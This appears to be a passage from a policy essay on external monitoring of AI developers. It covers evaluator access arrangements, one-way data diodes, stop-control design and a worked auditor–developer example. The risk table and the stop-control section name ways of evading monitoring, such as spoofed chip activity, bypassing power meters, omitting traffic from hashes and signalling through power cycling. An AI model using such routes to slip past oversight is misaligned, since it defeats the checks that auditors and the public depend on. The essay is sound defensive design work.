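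| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from one large training run | Other training runs are outside the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, tests of their alignment and the results | May not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals, including during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

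All of this access seems to run through people, company computers and accounts. By late November 2026, there was no public sign that any AI developer was sending telemetry to an outside monitor over a one-way link, although there were proposals to do so, such as those from Brundage and from Cankaya.

One explanation is that the companies are worried about a different danger, the loss of their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working on their premises might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic also relies on separation within METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects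 cannot see the embedded team's work. An outward diode does not reduce the risk of leaks, because it blocks only inward traffic and the companies are worried about information getting out.

OpenAI restricts which employees evaluators can talk to, as well as which data they can access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that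 OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators examine.

A feed could slightly reduce Apollo's dependence on OpenAI. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Hashes and counters that the feed had already sent out of the building might let Apollo confirm the date or size of a training run without OpenAI's help.

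The evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its public-facing systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes defences that include phishing-resistant logins, a list of approved devices and a check on every request to a model. These precautions are sensible, but a developer relying on them is trusting software that it doesn't run.

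### Rules in other industries

Nuclear plants and government agencies that handle secrets are the main users of diodes. Story and den Besten report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations for power plants often mention diodes. In a plant, the likely harm from a false command justifies the inconvenience of a diode. New Zealand's rules depend instead on how secret the connected networks are.

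An AI developer would do better to follow the nuclear sector's reasoning for a monitoring link, because its concern is that someone could use the link to send data in and sabotage its systems. It could require a one-way link wherever a change would be hard to detect or undo. This would include the machines that train a model, since a subtle change during training might survive in every later version. A test server with a copy of the model wouldn't need a one-way link, because the operator can wipe the server.

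Outside these fields diodes are less common. Story and den Besten cite an industry report that found diodes were less widely adopted than other security technologies and suggested their "reputation for complexity and cost" as a reason. The $70 diode shows that the optical parts needn't be expensive. The complexity is harder to avoid, because the buyer has to replace ordinary two-way software and decide beforehand what to send. AI developers change their systems constantly, so they would have to revise that decision more often than power plant operators do.

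### The arguments for software and for hardware

Software access is cheap, flexible and easy to revoke. For a short project between parties that broadly trust each other, such as Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI, building and inspecting a one-way link would probably take more effort than the extra protection is worth.

An honest monitor can still be hacked, and cancelling its account helps only if the operator notices the breach in time. In the Kubernetes case, the audit log would not have shown the intruder's commands.

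The argument for a one-way hardware link is that it keeps working even if the monitor's own security fails, and that it depends on only a few parts that both sides can inspect.

Money for one-way hardware is better spent on permanent connections, while accounts are easier to justify for temporary, supervised work. In Anthropic's arrangement, the monitor's staff use laptops that Anthropic supplies, and Anthropic's staff can see who is in the office and take the laptops back. A cable that runs day and night to another organisation's building isn't supervised in this way. However, if the monitor's staff already have laptops and accounts on the operator's internal systems, a diode on the telemetry feed closes a narrow path but leaves a much wider one open.

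### Keeping the stop control separate

A monitor may also want the power to halt an AI system. Stop commands have to travel into the system, so they should use a path separate from the telemetry link. If a receiver were added to that link for stop commands, an intruder could attack it with other input.

If the two sides agree on an outside stop control, it can be a separate wire to a switch, with no network connection and no ability to carry data. Once used, the switch should keep the system off until an employee resets it by hand. Otherwise the monitor could signal to a program inside by switching the system on and off.

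The two sides also have to decide what happens if the wire breaks. If the system runs until a stop signal arrives, an operator can disable the control by cutting the wire. If the system runs only while a signal keeps arriving, cutting the wire halts it, so a saboteur or a careless builder can stop a training run. The continuous-signal design suits a treaty between rivals better, while the stop-signal design suits a commercial audit, where a false stop is the more likely problem.

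Missing telemetry is a poor trigger for an automatic stop, so a person should investigate before halting the AI system. The Macs that Story and den Besten used crashed within three days on long transfers. A rule that halted the AI system at each missed heartbeat would have stopped it every time a Mac crashed.

### A worked example

Larch, a fictional developer, has 10,000 AI chips in 200 racks. Fenwick, a fictional auditor, has a two-year contract to check that Larch serves customers only with the audited model and runs no large undeclared training jobs. Larch trusts Fenwick's staff but worries about an intruder in Fenwick's network, because Fenwick also works for two of Larch's rivals.

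They choose a diode like the one Jones and Bowersox built for voting machines, with its LEDs and light sensors in plain view. It runs at 9,600 bit/s, which leaves 960 bytes a second for data after framing bits, so the monitoring feed has to stay within that rate.

| Data | Size | Bytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and network traffic of each chip, every five minutes | 10,000 × 4 bytes | 133 |
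| Power use of each rack, signed by its meter, every five minutes | 200 × 72 bytes | 48 |
| Hashes of customer traffic, five a second | 5 × 32 bytes | 160 |
| Total | | 341 |

Sending everything twice uses 682 bytes a second and leaves room for sequence numbers and heartbeats. Stealing even a heavily compressed copy of a large model would take months at this speed. Larch keeps its own copy of the feed by pointing a second receiver at the LEDs.

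Five hashes a second is coarse. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, one hash covers four million tokens. Fenwick challenges 300 hashes a month, and Larch has to produce the traffic and rerun it on separate computers that both sides have inspected. Suppose Larch had used another model for 1% of the batches. The chance of catching it within a month would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

if every check of a false batch exposes it. Rerunning 1.2 billion tokens at the same speed would take the equivalent of one chip for a week. Larch also has to store a month of traffic, about 10 petabytes on the worst-case figures that Cankaya and colleagues use.

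Fenwick delivers its challenges in person. Two auditors spend two days a month at Larch, a total of 48 working days a year, which probably costs far more than the link. They name the hashes, read transcripts and question a copy of the model on a separate server. They use a Larch workstation with a read-only account that works nowhere else, and an employee stays in the room. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which part of an audit team would see very sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

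Interviews are exempt from supervision because staff might not speak freely in front of a colleague. Reuters reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, and Larch agrees to them.

If the feed shows something alarming, Fenwick can demand an extra visit within two days. Larch can't rewrite its stored customer traffic without detection in the meantime, because Fenwick already holds the hashes. Fenwick has no stop control, but it can telephone a named manager at Larch to request a stop. The manager must answer within an hour and record the reason for any refusal.

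Several risks remain:

| Remaining risk | Who bears it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's software reports false chip activity | Fenwick | Signed power readings that have to agree with it |
| Larch powers a rack around its meter | Fenwick | Unannounced inspections of the cables |
| Larch leaves some traffic out of the hashes | Fenwick | Comparing power use with the amount of declared work |
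| An intruder sends out a password or key in the feed | Larch | A filter that enforces the format; nothing catches a well-hidden short message |
| A repair opens a path back | Larch | Repeating the negative test after each repair |
| An auditor finds a flaw in the read-only account | Larch | Supervision, and data copied to a separate machine |
| An auditor remembers a trade secret | Larch | The contract, and a ban on the same person auditing a rival |
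| Larch ignores a correct warning | The public | Fenwick's right to publish the warning and Larch's answer |

The last risk falls on people who had no part in the agreement, and no choice of link would change that.

If Fenwick worked for a rival government, Larch could hardly let its staff sit at a workstation every month, so the challenges would have to reach the auditing computers over a separate inward link. For a six-week pilot, the two sides could leave out the diode and keep the supervised sessions.
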